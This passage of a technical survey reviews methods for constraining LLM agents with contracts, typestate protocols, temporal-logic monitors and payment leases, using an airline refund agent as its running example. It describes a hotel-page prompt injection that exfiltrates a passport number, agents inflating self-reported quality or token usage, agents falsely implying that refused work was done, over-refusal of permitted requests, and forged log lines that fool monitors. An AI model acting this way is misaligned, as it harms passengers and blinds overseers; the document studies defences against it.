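The `reason` field accepts only three values. *Control-Data Flow Separation* (Zhang, Murtaza and colleagues, 2026) uses closed sets like this in systems where several models pass work to one another. Its Python library, cdsep, splits each model's output into a control part and a free-text part, and the program bases its decisions only on the control part. In the paper's example, a leading agent assigns work to one of three others. The developer gives its `target` field the type `Literal["w1", "w2", "w3"]`, which permits exactly those three strings.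 If the model outputs any other value, the program does not act on it. It queries the model again, up to a fixed number of times, or falls back to a default action, which for a refund would have to be a refusal.

Zhang and colleagues built the library to solve a problem similar to the one with Xi's persona edits. Optimisation software that automatically rewrites prompts to improve a system's results can damage the formatting instructions that the surrounding program depends on. In a test on writing reviews of scientific papers, an optimiser called TextGrad could edit the prompts freely, and the system produced no usable output. When the formatting instructions were in a part of the prompt that the optimiser could not edit, every run finished with valid control values, although in some runs the model needed several attempts.

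Valid values can still be wrong. In a test on insurance cases that underwriters had rated, all the system's answers came from the permitted list of 15 ratings, but only 36.7% were correct. When Zhang and colleagues added their components one at a time in the review task, the schema alone raised the share of valid runs from 0% to 100%. Retries barely changed the quality score, which rose from 26.9 to 38.0 only when the optimiser also received feedback on individual examples.

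Some systems go further and restrict the model as it generates, so that it can only produce output that fits the schema. This would rule out "320 dollars" as an amount, but it wouldn't prevent the model from writing $3,200 instead of $320, since both fit the schema.

### Why a model satisfies a contract only with some probability

The refund contract treats the model as a caller whose requests code may refuse. Leoveanu-Condrei (2025), in *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design*, instead puts the contract around the model, so that the model's own output has to satisfy it. "DbC" stands for design by contract, Meyer's term. The paper defines an agent as a combination of five things:

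A = ⟨M, Π, Θ, T, C⟩

M is the set of models the agent controls, and Π is the agent's instructions. Θ contains settings such as the number of retries and the temperature, which controls how much the model's output varies. T is the set of types the agent can handle, and C is the set of contracts it must satisfy.

For each call, the layer checks the input's type and then the preconditions. The model then generates an output of the required type, and the layer checks the postconditions. When a condition fails, the layer can put the error message into a new prompt and let the model try again, up to a limit. It keeps earlier error messages in the prompt so that the model doesn't alternate between the same mistakes.

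In the logic of ordinary programs, {P} S {Q} means that if condition P holds before program S runs, condition Q holds when it finishes. This guarantee doesn't hold for a language model because it samples its output, so the same prompt can produce a valid answer one time and an invalid one the next. Leoveanu-Condrei therefore adds a success probability to the statement, estimated from the share of recent calls that satisfied the contract.

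Retries raise this probability. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, at least one of n attempts would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that succeeds 80% of the time would reach 99.2% with three attempts. But real attempts are not independent, and a model that has misunderstood a rule may fail the same way each time.

The probability applies to whether the model produces an acceptable output. A $3,200 refund is still certain to be refused, because comparing that amount with the fare is ordinary arithmetic. The airline can therefore guarantee that its agent never pays more than the fare, but not that the agent will submit every refund a passenger is owed.

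Two features of the layer would be dangerous in a payment system. Its repair step can use the model to fill in missing fields, but an invented booking reference might belong to another customer. The layer also runs a fallback method at the end of every call, even when the contract has failed, so that the system keeps working. Leoveanu-Condrei intends this method to return a safe default. If a programmer put the payment in this method, the airline would pay refunds that had failed the contract.

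The paper also proposes that two agents satisfying the same contracts are equivalent with respect to those contracts, and differ only in their success probability, their cost and how demanding a contract they could satisfy. This would help an airline compare models before replacing one. But the equivalence covers only what the contracts express, so two models that both respect the refund cap could still treat passengers very differently. The paper reports no experiments.

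### Limits on resources

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, extend the contract from one call to everything an agent uses during a task. They cite a case in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. Their contract has seven parts:

C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)

A contract specifies the input, the output, the skills the agent may use, the resource limits, the time limit, the success criteria and the conditions for termination. It begins as a draft and becomes active when the system reserves the resources. It then ends as fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated from outside.

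For each resource i, consumption must not exceed the budget, written cᵢ(t) ≤ bᵢ. The rule for ending a contract is slightly inconsistent with this, because it counts consumption equal to the budget as a violation. A refund of $320 against a limit of $320 would satisfy the first rule and break the second, so the airline would have to choose one before writing the code.

The success score is the sum of the weights of the criteria that hold, and it must reach a threshold. This makes sense for judging a research report, where good sources may compensate for clumsy writing. It would be a mistake for the conditions on a refund, because meeting other conditions could compensate for a failed ownership check.

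Ye and Tan distinguish soft enforcement, where the prompt states how much budget remains, from hard enforcement, where a program counts consumption after each action and stops the agent at the limit. Even hard enforcement can't prevent a call from exceeding the limit, because the program gets the call's token count only when the call ends. In one test run, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the program stopped it.

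Money is easier to limit because the amount of a refund is in the request. The airline's program can subtract $320 from the daily budget before it pays. If several agents share the budget, the program must check the budget and subtract from it in one indivisible step. Otherwise two agents could both see $400 remaining and each pay $320. When one agent delegates work to others, Ye and Tan require that the budgets it hands out total no more than its own.

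In a test on 70 programming problems, average consumption fell from 34,606 tokens without the limits to 3,461 with them, while the success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%. The drop in success rate is not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but the test is too small to rule out a real loss. The limited agents also had at most three rounds of revision instead of six and received reminders about their budget, so it is unclear which measure reduced consumption. Without limits, the standard deviation was about 73,000 tokens, twice the average, which suggests that a few runaway cases accounted for much of the consumption. Preventing such cases is probably the best reason for an airline to set these limits.

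### Asserted and attested fields

The model fills in some fields of the refund contract, and the governing layer fills in others with values it has looked up. A check on a field the model filled in tests whether the value has the right form, but not whether it is true. Suppose a passenger has a non-refundable fare, which the airline refunds only if it cancelled the flight. If the precondition only required `reason` to be `airline_cancelled`, the model could satisfy it by choosing that value, and the passenger could persuade the model to do so. The contract above instead takes the flight's status from the airline's records, so the model's `reason` is useful only for statistics.

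*The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* measures what can happen when a program relies on asserted values. It simulates a router that sends each task to the agent with the highest self-reported quality score. In a simulation with ten agents, three overstated their quality by 0.35 to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. The router sent every task to one of these three, and the average quality of the work was 0.55, compared with 0.68 for choosing at random and 0.95 for choosing by true quality. The effect depends on how many agents exaggerate and by how much. Self-reported scores did worse than random choice in 10 of 36 variations of the simulation.

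A test with real Claude models had a result in the same direction. Routing by self-reported scores earned 8.90 out of 10, while random choice and routing by verified scores both earned 9.30. The test therefore shows no benefit from verification over choosing at random. It had only ten tasks, so it is weak evidence either way.

The paper proposes labelling each score as self-claimed, observed by the system, attested by an outside issuer or measured on an external benchmark. The router could then ignore self-claimed scores. But the paper provides no infrastructure for issuing or verifying attestations, and its own contracts still depend on assertions. An agent that delegates a task can set a limit of 6,000 tokens, but it checks the limit only after the work is done, and the agent doing the work can misreport its usage. Success criteria such as "include revenue figures" are free text, which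 code can't reliably test.

In *ETA*, Chen, Huai and colleagues (2026) do not let the model set the important fields. In their robot-control system, a language model proposes one tool call at a time, such as moving the gripper. An interface checks the call's structure, origin and authority, and whether the required evidence exists, such as evidence that the model has identified the target object. It then carries out the call and returns a typed result with separate fields for outputs, changes of state and diagnostics. The host program, which runs outside the model, declares whether each tool only reads data or changes the world.

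A task counts as successful only if the host issues a receipt whose execution and session identifiers match the current call. Neither the model's text nor a tool's ordinary output can create such a receipt. In a test of 400 simulated runs, 56 succeeded, and another 24 ended when the model submitted a status report although the simulator had not confirmed success. A system that relied on the model's report might have counted some of those 24 as successes. The airline can apply the same rule by marking a refund as paid only when it has the bank's receipt for that payment.

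Attested fields can also be wrong. Xu and colleagues deliberately had a trusted source mislabel tools that change data as read-only. Unsafe actions got through in 9,302 of 9,584 cases, and in none when the labels were correct. A digital signature can prove who wrote a label and that nobody changed it afterwards, but it can't prove that the label is correct.

### Lost replies and repeated payments

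The path above assumes that the bank's reply arrives. Suppose the bank pays the $320, but the connection fails before the airline receives the receipt. The program gets a timeout, as it would if the request had never reached the bank. Retrying could therefore pay the passenger twice, but not retrying could leave her unpaid.

*Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes tools an agent can call correctly from tools it can also operate safely when something goes wrong. The refund tool is callable because the model can write a valid request. It isn't fully operable if two situations look the same to the agent and no single next action is safe in both. A more capable model might identify the situation correctly more often, but it can't guarantee the right choice without the missing information.

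The airline can solve this by letting the program check with the bank whether a payment with a certain key exists. It can also make requests *idempotent*, so that repeating one has no further effect. If the key has already been used, the bank returns the original receipt instead of paying again. Zhao and Zhao use such keys when an agent moves between servers. A related protection, the guarded write, changes a record only if it is still in the state that the agent last read.

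Wang tested these remedies with three current models on the same tasks and faults, changing only the interface. When replies got lost after an action had taken effect, the better interface reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points. When data or permissions changed between planning and acting, it reduced unsafe changes by 50.0 points. Checking the final state reduced false claims about the outcome by 27.8 points on average, with a reduction of 47.9 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and none for GPT-5.6 Sol, which already reported its results cautiously. Wang triggered the faults deliberately, mostly in artificial environments, so the results don't measure how often an airline would face them.

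A payment key prevents a duplicate only if the second request carries the same key as the first. After a timeout, an agent may make a new plan and submit the same payment as if it were a new request. Xu and colleagues describe an agent with permission to transfer $500 once. It receives a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the confirmation is lost. The agent asks again, receives a new token and transfers another $500, so the user's single permission leads to two payments even though each token was used only once.

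The value check in the refund contract gives some protection, because nothing remains refundable once the program has recorded the first $320. But after a lost reply, that record may not exist yet. Even with up-to-date records, the check can miss repeated smaller refunds. If the airline owed the passenger $100, the agent could pay it three times without exceeding the $320 fare.

Xu and colleagues measured how often agents repeat themselves in this way. They gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions with four kinds of uncertain outcome, across 10,152 runs. The agents submitted an equivalent request again in 39.8% of all runs, and in 58.0% of those where the confirmation was lost. Trying again is often reasonable when an action seems to have failed, so these requests aren't necessarily mistakes by the model.

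Their solution, CapLease, records the permission itself instead of the tokens issued for it. A permission has three parts:

α = (σ, e, b)

Here σ is the action in a standardised form, including the user, the full arguments and the resource it affects; e is the confirmation event, such as the passenger's click; and b is the number of times the action may run. A database allows only one record for each combination of action and confirmation, so a second request with the same combination returns the existing record instead of creating a new permission.

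Each permitted run then goes through three states. It starts as "issued" and becomes "prepared" when the program admits it for execution. This change is indivisible, so only one of two simultaneous requests can succeed, which would prevent the kind of double approval that Xi found in his pilot. During this step, the program also creates the payment key, before it contacts the bank. The run becomes "committed" when the bank returns a receipt with that key. If the connection fails before the receipt arrives, the program finds the prepared record and repeats the request with the same key.

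Under these rules, the number of payments can't exceed b as long as the bank recognises repeated keys. If it doesn't, CapLease can still limit how many runs it admits, but not how many payments the bank makes. Xu and colleagues confirmed this in a test where the service didn't recognise repeated keys and duplicates occurred again.

The system must also recognise when two differently written requests mean the same thing. In a test with 648 pairs of calls, rules written for each tool reduced the share of equivalent calls that went unrecognised from 13.9% to 0.9%. Confirmations need similar care, because CapLease will allow a second payment if the airline's website shows the passenger a new refund button after a timeout and treats her second click as a new confirmation.

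In a comparison on 282 workflows, checking authority alone stopped every unauthorised first action but let every repeated one through. Limiting repetition alone did the reverse, and combining the two stopped both. Xu and colleagues also killed and restarted the program's processes in 12,000 tests, and it produced no duplicates, provided the receiving service recognised the keys. The extra steps took an average of 0.92 milliseconds.

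CapLease gives the program that executes the action a signed description of the permission. Xu and colleagues found that an ordinary server-side record with the same states and rules, but no signed description, gave the same protection against repetition. An airline could therefore get this protection from a table in its existing payment database.

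## Contracts that govern the order of actions

The refund contract checks one request at a time. Suppose the airline also wants its agent to describe every change to a booking and get the passenger's consent before making it. The call that moves her to the 9:40 flight has the same name and arguments whether or not she has agreed, so checking the call alone can't show whether she consented.

The refund contract handles this for one tool with its `confirmation` field, which the governing layer fills in from the passenger's click. Someone has to write code that records the click, links it to the right change and clears it afterwards, and do the same for every other tool. A contract on the order of actions states the rule once for the whole session.

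### Rules that depend on what came before

*Sapien* (2026), a paper on a policy engine for agents, gives the example of a user who asks her agent to refund the person who sent her money last week. A list of permitted tools can restrict the agent to `list_transactions` and `send_money`, but it still allows a payment of any size to anyone. A policy that uses earlier results can require the agent to list the transactions first, and then to pay only a sender and an amount that appear in them.

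Some policies need more of this memory than others. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) analysed the written policies of three simulated customer-service departments. It put the share of procedural requirements, such as identifying the customer or asking for confirmation, at 67.4% for an airline, about 100% for a shop and 98.0% for a telephone company. The share of requirements that steps follow a fixed order was 4.7% for the airline, 3.6% for the shop and 54.0% for the telephone company.

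The rule "Ask before you change anything" belongs to the larger group. Code can check it when the agent tries to make a change, if the code has recorded the passenger's answer. Telephone troubleshooting is harder because the agent has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to do and verify the result, often without making any change of its own that a check could block. A simple protocol that is enough for an airline would therefore be of little use to a telephone company.

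### Two ideas from programming languages

*Typestate*, which Strom and Yemini introduced in 1986, makes an object's available operations depend on its current state. For example, a program may read from a file while it is open but not after closing it. A compiler that tracks the state can catch a read from a closed file before the program runs.

*Session types*, which Honda and others developed from 1993 onwards, apply a similar idea to conversations between programs. A session type might require one program to send a number, receive a yes or no, and then stop. The compiler checks that each program follows its side of the exchange.

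Both methods assume that the compiler can read every party's code. It can't do this for a language model, whose next call depends on its weights, its context and chance. Nobody can prove in advance that the model will ask before it pays, so another program has to monitor the conversation and enforce the protocol at run time. Researchers on session types had already built such monitors for network participants whose code they couldn't check.

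### The refund protocol in Concordat

Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, applies typestate to LLM agents with a Python library of about 850 lines. A protocol has five parts:

P = (S, A, s₀, F, δ)

S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, s₀ is the start state and F is the set of final states. The transitions, δ, specify which actions are legal in each state and where they lead. If an action can lead to several states, the tool's return value can determine which one the session enters.

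Programmers don't write these sets by hand. They write an agent as an ordinary Python class and mark each of its methods with the state in which it is legal and the state that follows. Sikaroudi's example is an agent for refunds:

| State | What the model may request | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| `start` | `verify_identity` | `verified` if the check succeeds, otherwise `denied` |
| `verified` | `propose_refund` | `awaiting_approval` |
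| `awaiting_approval` | `approve_refund`, which a person decides | `refunded` or `denied` |
| `refunded` or `denied` | Nothing | The session is over |

Suppose a passenger asks for $320 back. The session is in `start`, so the model can only call `verify_identity`. The check succeeds, and the session moves to `verified`. The model then proposes a $320 refund, and the session moves to `awaiting_approval`. When the model requests approval, a staff member sees the question "Refund $320?" and accepts, which moves the session to `refunded`. If the model had tried to propose the refund first, Concordat would have rejected the call before any of the method's code ran, and the session would have stayed in `start`.

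The protocol controls the order of the calls but not their contents. Both `propose_refund` and `approve_refund` take an amount, and no transition requires them to match. The example also doesn't include a payment. The state `refunded` only records that someone approved the refund, so the airline would need a further step that calls the bank and handles a lost reply. It would still need the value and ownership checks from the refund contract.

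Concordat checks five conditions when a programmer defines a protocol. There must be at least one final state, and final states must allow no actions. Every transition must lead to a state, every state must be reachable from the start, and every state must have a path to a final state. The ban on actions in final states would catch a mistake that let the model propose another refund after a denial. The requirement for a path to a final state would catch the error if a programmer sent rejected requests to a new state called `under_review` and forgot to add a way out.

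These checks find dead ends in the diagram, but they can't ensure that a session finishes. The person who has to approve the refund may never answer, or the model may stop calling tools.

### Withheld tools and human decisions

On each turn, Concordat gives the model only the tools that are legal in the current state. It also turns off parallel tool calls so that the model cannot choose a second call before the first has changed the state. If the model names a withheld tool anyway, it receives an error. The tests with MCP tools used the same principle, and unauthorised calls stopped once a program removed the forbidden tools from the catalogue. The list in those tests was fixed, whereas Concordat changes its list as the session proceeds.

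In the first live run, the model treated an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was no longer on the list of available tools. Sikaroudi then added a sentence to the prompt explaining that tools appear step by step, and made each tool result end with the actions now available.

*ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) also computes a new list of tools at each step, but from facts rather than named states. Each tool declares what information it requires and produces. For instance, a refund tool that requires a booking record could stay off the list until another tool had fetched one. This is meant to keep irrelevant or premature tools from distracting the model, so it is mainly an aid to reliability.

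Concordat treats human approval as a step in the protocol. The model can request approval, but the decision comes from an *approver*, a function that the airline supplies. Since every route to `refunded` passes through this step, a persuasive message can't make the model skip it. But the library can't ensure that a person makes the decision, and an airline could supply a function that approves everything. A human reviewer can also be misled by the summary on the screen.

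Approval may take hours, but Concordat can't yet keep a session alive after its process ends. An airline whose supervisors don't work at weekends would have to add this feature. Sessions also have budgets for tokens, tool calls and dollars, which an agent must divide when it hands over work. An early version had a defect in this accounting.

### Keeping a subclass from bypassing its parent

An airline's central team might write the refund agent and let regional teams adapt it. In Python, a regional team would do this with a *subclass*, which inherits the methods of a parent class and can add to or replace them. With ordinary inheritance, the team could add a tool that leads straight to `refunded`.

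When a subclass is defined, Concordat compares its protocol with the parent's. In every possible run of the subclass, the actions it shares with the parent must form a sequence that the parent allows. Whenever the subclass enters a state that the parent also has, the parent must be able to be in that state after the same sequence of shared actions. The subclass can't add final states, and the parent's human steps must remain human.

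A subclass that adds a fraud check between `verified` and `propose_refund` would pass, because without the check its run is the same as the parent's. In Sikaroudi's example of a bad subclass, a new tool, `instant_refund`, jumps to `refunded`. Ignoring that tool leaves an empty sequence, which the parent allows. However, an empty sequence leaves the parent in `start`, not `refunded`, so Concordat rejects the subclass and reports the route the subclass should have taken.

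The comparison always ends because both protocols have finitely many states, but it covers only the diagrams. A regional team could add a tool that pays a passenger from inside its own code and then returns to `verified`, and the comparison would ignore it as an extra step. A subclass that can only deny refunds would also pass, because it doesn't have to offer every choice the parent offers. The central team would therefore still have to review the code of new tools.

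### A test with impatient customers

Sikaroudi tested withholding on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a public benchmark for customer-service agents. One language model plays a customer with a given request, and another acts as the agent, with the airline's tools and written policy. The agent passes a task if the database ends in the expected state and the customer has received the required information. The policy requires the agent to list the details of any change and get an explicit "yes" before making it.

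The protocol for this test had only two working states, `chatting` and `confirmed`. The agent could look things up in either state, but could change the database only in `confirmed`. A customer message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" moved the session to `confirmed`, and any other customer message moved it back. The test therefore didn't cover human approval or subclasses.

The benchmark's usual customers readily say yes when the agent asks for confirmation. With them, neither the standard agent nor the Concordat agent broke the rule when Claude Haiku 5.5 was the model, and each passed 44 of 50 tasks. Sikaroudi then told the customers to act hurried and to answer the first request for confirmation with something like "I already told you what I want, just do it and stop asking". They would say yes only if the agent asked again, so an agent that asked twice could still complete every task.

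| Model | Agent | Tasks passed | Runs with an unconfirmed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 112 of 128 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 |
| gpt-4.1 | Standard | 20 of 50 | 13 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 |

The zeros follow from the design, because the gate and the metric use the same definition of "yes", so the informative result is how often the standard agent broke the rule. Sikaroudi read the customer messages that preceded 49 of the standard agent's unconfirmed changes. In 47 cases, the customer had pushed back or sent a message that didn't confirm the change, such as a user ID. In the other two, both in the same task, the customer had said "go ahead". Counting those as consent would lower gpt-4.1's count from 13 tasks to 12.

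"Just do it" should not count as consent, and one of the gpt-4.1 conversations shows the value of asking again. A customer who wanted to downgrade his family's flights gave that reply when the agent summarised the change. The standard agent made a new booking he had not asked for, later altered the original one, and failed the task. The Concordat agent restated the change, received a yes, and made the one correct change.

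The keyword check is still a poor measure of consent. Sikaroudi points out that it would accept "yes, but not that one". A yes to an unrelated question would also unlock the tools. Once unlocked, the tools accept any arguments until the customer's next message. He recommends a button instead, which the airline could tie to one exact change, as in the refund contract.

The effect on task success is uncertain. With Haiku, the Concordat agent passed seven fewer runs than the standard agent. This difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.17), but 128 runs are too few to exclude a real loss of several percentage points. In 11 of the 13 runs that only the standard agent passed, the Concordat agent gave up and transferred the customer to a human. Sikaroudi then added instructions to stay polite, restate the change and ask again. With these instructions and gpt-4.1, the Concordat agent passed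 two more tasks than the standard agent and transferred fewer customers (7 against 11). Because the model and the instructions changed together, it isn't clear which made the difference.

Sikaroudi designed the pressure scenario himself and tested it in one domain with customers played by language models, so the rates of 23% and 26% don't predict how often real passengers would get unconfirmed changes. The results show that a model that always follows a rule in its prompt with cooperative customers can still break it often when customers are impatient.

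### Why the benchmark missed the violations

In the first Haiku run with impatient customers, the standard agent made unconfirmed changes in 13 tasks, and τ-bench gave full marks for 8 of them. These customers objected to being asked to confirm but still wanted the change, so the database usually ended up as expected. A score based on the final database doesn't show whether the agent skipped the confirmation step.

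The same kind of scoring can reward an agent for doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that returned immediately passed 38% of the original airline tasks. In many tasks, the correct response is to refuse a request, and an idle agent leaves the database in the same state as one that checks the fare rules and refuses. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a page on a public leaderboard for agents, also lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original tasks. That count doesn't apply directly to Sikaroudi's test, because he used version 1.0.1 and, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, version 1.0.0 introduced a set of corrected tasks in March 2026.

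Newer evaluations score the process separately from the outcome. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer service in regulated industries, scores both for each run and calls a right outcome with a failed process a "false-pass". *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls the same problem "corrupt success". An airline could test its own agent this way using its logs, as long as they record what the passenger agreed to and when.

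### Temporal contracts in ContrAgent

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, leave the tool list alone and check each call after the model has proposed it. Their system, ContrAgent, can apply the same rules to live calls and to recorded runs. It uses linear temporal logic over finite traces, a notation for stating what must hold over a sequence of events that eventually ends. This is their rule that a refund may happen only after a policy check, with the tool names written out:

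(¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund

The symbol ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or", U means "until" and G means "always". The left half requires that no refund happens until a check does. The right half covers sessions in which no refund ever happens. Without it, a session in which a passenger only asked about baggage would violate the contract, because "until" requires the check to happen eventually.

A program can enforce this formula with three states: no check yet, checked, and failed. A session starts in "no check yet", and looking up a booking doesn't change the state. Running the policy check moves the session to "checked", where refunds are allowed. Requesting a refund before the check would move the session to "failed", which no later action can undo, so ContrAgent blocks the call and removes it from the record. It then sends the model a message explaining the problem, such as an instruction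 to call `check_policy` first.

In this form, one check permits any number of refunds on any booking. ContrAgent can add counters, limits and comparisons with stored values. In one example, an agent has approval but requests $50 when the limit is $42, so the monitor blocks the request.

Each contract also includes an assumption about the agent's environment. The airline might assume that its policy service returns valid authorisation data, and require the agent to pay no more than the authorised limit. If the data are invalid, the monitor reports a failed assumption rather than a violation by the agent. Meyer's preconditions and postconditions assign responsibility for a fault in a similar way.

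Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, a benchmark in which agents must follow written procedures in seven domains, including banks and hotels. They measured success as the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and safety as the share of forbidden tasks it didn't carry out. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model.

| Method | Success | Safety | Added time per task |
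|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 seconds |
| A second model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 seconds |

The prompt made the agent much safer, but also led it to refuse many permitted requests. With a weaker model, safety under the prompt fell to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. The comparison favours ContrAgent, because its contracts came from the same formal procedures that the benchmark uses to define permitted tasks. An airline would first have to translate its policy from ordinary language, and any mistake in the translation would carry over into every verdict. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs, the contracts caught about 75%. They attribute almost all the rest to rules missing from the contracts.

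ContrAgent can also find violations that outcome scores miss. Xiao and colleagues applied 37 policy rules to recorded runs from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. On the airline tasks, GPT-4.1 reached the right outcome in all four attempts on 40% of tasks, but did so without breaking a rule on only 28%. For Claude 3.7, the share of tasks with four successful, rule-abiding attempts was zero in every domain. This was mostly due to a rule about form, which forbids writing text to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Nearly all of Claude 3.7's successful runs broke that rule, and without it the shares were 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains.

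They also replayed the AgentDojo benchmark's recorded prompt-injection attacks on 22 models. Contracts written without knowledge of the attacks would have reduced the attacks' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%, while blocking 0.8% of legitimate work. However, these contracts used the benchmark's description of each task to recognise legitimate recipients, and an airline wouldn't have such a description for a passenger's request. Most of the attacks that got through involved no harmful tool call.

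### The record that temporal rules need

A formula about the past is only useful if the past is on record. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed AgentDojo runs through an existing monitor with a more expressive logic. One of their rules is:

□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))

The formula requires that before an agent does anything destructive to an object a, someone has approved that action for a. Here, □ means "always", ∀ means "for every", and ◆ means "at some earlier point". An airline could use this form to require that each cancellation has an earlier approval for the same booking.

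Five such rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o, but also 29.3% of harmless runs. In the banking tasks, they flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. This happened because the AgentDojo records contain no approvals, so the condition after the arrow never held and the rules flagged every action of a risky type. A list of forbidden verbs would have flagged the same actions. These results therefore show little about the logic itself, but they do show that rules requiring approval will also flag approved actions if the approvals aren't logged, for example if an airline doesn't log the passenger's click.

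The record also has to be trustworthy. Kekatos and colleagues tested rules about where a value, such as the recipient of a payment, had come from. An attacker who planted a single line in the record could defeat a simple version of the check in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying the value to the lookup that was supposed to produce it blocked this attack without adding false alarms. For the same reason, an approval should count only if the governing layer wrote it, not if it merely appears in a booking's remarks field.

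### Checking a plan before it runs

If the agent writes out a plan, code can examine several steps before the first one takes effect. Pact (Programmatic Agent Control Types), a programming language presented at PLDI in June 2026, treats an agent's plan as a program. Tool calls, questions to people and the model's reasoning are all typed expressions, so the language can check whether the result of one step fits the next.

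While the program runs, the model can also generate new parts of it, including types, smaller workflows and policies that restrict later operations. Pact checks each part against the surrounding program as soon as the model produces that part. A recovery mechanism called self-healing is meant to keep long tasks going when a part fails. Pact's developers report that this cut the model's output to nearly a third and halved the running time, compared with systems that rely on assertions. The results don't measure how often Pact would stop an unconfirmed change. The airline would still have to state that a booking change needs confirmation.

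*ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks the order of operations in two stages. The compiler verifies the order in advance where the program's possible paths allow it, and a monitor checks the rest as the program runs. For example, the system could prove in advance that a fixed refund procedure always asks for approval, but it would need the monitor if the model chose the next step during the conversation. In tests with sample programs and coding agents, the system enforced the order without a mismatch. Customer conversations probably leave more of the checking to the monitor, since a passenger can change her mind at any point.

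### Restricting the choice or judging it afterwards

Concordat mostly prevents illegal calls by not offering the tool, while ContrAgent lets the model propose the call and then refuses it. In the first Haiku run with impatient customers, the Concordat agent attempted an early change only once. Withholding tools avoids wasted calls, and it reduced the cost of that run from $1.76 to $1.64, probably because the model received fewer tool descriptions. But the tool list can't enforce a limit that depends on the arguments. If a $42 refund is legal and a $50 refund is not, the refund tool still has to be on the list, so Concordat also checks each call as a fallback.

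Sikaroudi compared Concordat only with an agent that had no enforcement, so his test can't show whether withholding a tool works better than refusing a call. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) come closer to such a comparison in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* They gave agents multi-step projects in which the user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and mentioned finished ones again. With ten steps, Qwen3-235B completed 38% of projects without an error when it had only the conversation. An accurate checklist raised this to 55%, an explicit instruction on each turn to 84%, and a gate that also refused illegal actions to 98%. When the model reasoned before each reply, the range narrowed to between 80% and 95%, and the gate was no longer significantly better than the instructions alone.

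They also built a gate from τ²-bench's airline policy. It raised the same model's success rate from 39% to 54% and cut the share of runs with a wrong change to the database from 54% to 35%. None of the remaining wrong changes broke a rule in the gate, so the model often made mistakes that the rules didn't cover. The gate didn't help a smaller model that rarely broke the rules.

A gate can also make an agent perform worse if it gets the state wrong. In another benchmark, the agent had to recognise from free text when a task was due, and the gate used a language model to decide this. The gate often refused correct actions, and the smaller model's score fell from 63% to 55%. Concordat's search for the word "yes" has a similar weakness, because it also derives the session's state from free text.

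Refusals can also mislead the user. In 70 of 86 cases, the smaller model's reply implied that it had completed work the gate had refused. Telling the model about the refusal in the same turn eliminated these false reports. For an airline, preventing them matters almost as much as the refusal itself, since a passenger who believes she has a new flight may miss the old one.

Checking only the final action can come too late to help with long procedures. Using GPT 5.4, Kang and colleagues measured how often an agent succeeded in all four attempts at a telephone-company task. The rate was 19% without help, 20% with a check on each change, and 61% with PolicyGuide, which tracks the whole procedure and gives the agent the next missing step. For the airline, the rates were 46%, 58% and 62%. PolicyGuide's smaller advantage over the check on each change is as expected, because the airline's policy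 has few fixed sequences. However, PolicyGuide relies on a language model to judge progress, and an agent can get a refused change through by immediately repeating it. PolicyGuide is therefore better suited to guiding the agent than to protecting the payment system.

None of these gates can make the model take a required action. ContrAgent can state that every refund must eventually lead to a confirmation message, but it has no action to block while the session continues, because the message may still come. At the end of the session, it can remind the model to send the message and record a failure if the message never arrives. If the airline must refund passengers whenever it cancels a flight, ordinary code should start those refunds without waiting for the model to request them.

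## Types that limit side effects and the flow of information

Suppose the airline gives its agent a tool, `send_itinerary`, that emails a booking's details with a short covering text. A passenger asks the agent to send her itinerary to her hotel, and the agent looks up the address on the hotel's web page. Someone has changed the page to show a different address and added an instruction to include the passport number from the booking. The model follows the instruction and writes a call with a valid booking reference, a valid email address and a text of acceptable length. The passenger owns the booking and has agreed to the email, and no step is out of order, so the call passes a contract that checks form and order.

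The call doesn't show that the address came from a page a stranger could edit, or that the text contains data only the passenger and the airline may see. *LACUNA* (2026), a paper on agents that fill gaps in programs, likewise says that an ordinary type governs an action's shape but not its authority, meaning the effects it may have and the data it may use. Programming language researchers have developed richer types and labels that cover both effects and data.

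### What a type can record besides form

An *effect type* states what a piece of code may do apart from computing a result. In the language Haskell, a program that only calculates a whole number has the type `Int`, while a program that also reads a file or uses the network has a type marked `IO`. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a public calculator in which a language model answers each question by writing a small program that must have the type `Int`. If a user asks the calculator to delete all the files on the server and then compute the factorial of 5, the model may write a program that does both. Deleting files is an `IO` operation, which makes the whole program `IO`, so the type checker rejects it before it runs. The airline could let a model write fare calculations under the same rule, since code of type `Int` can't make payments.

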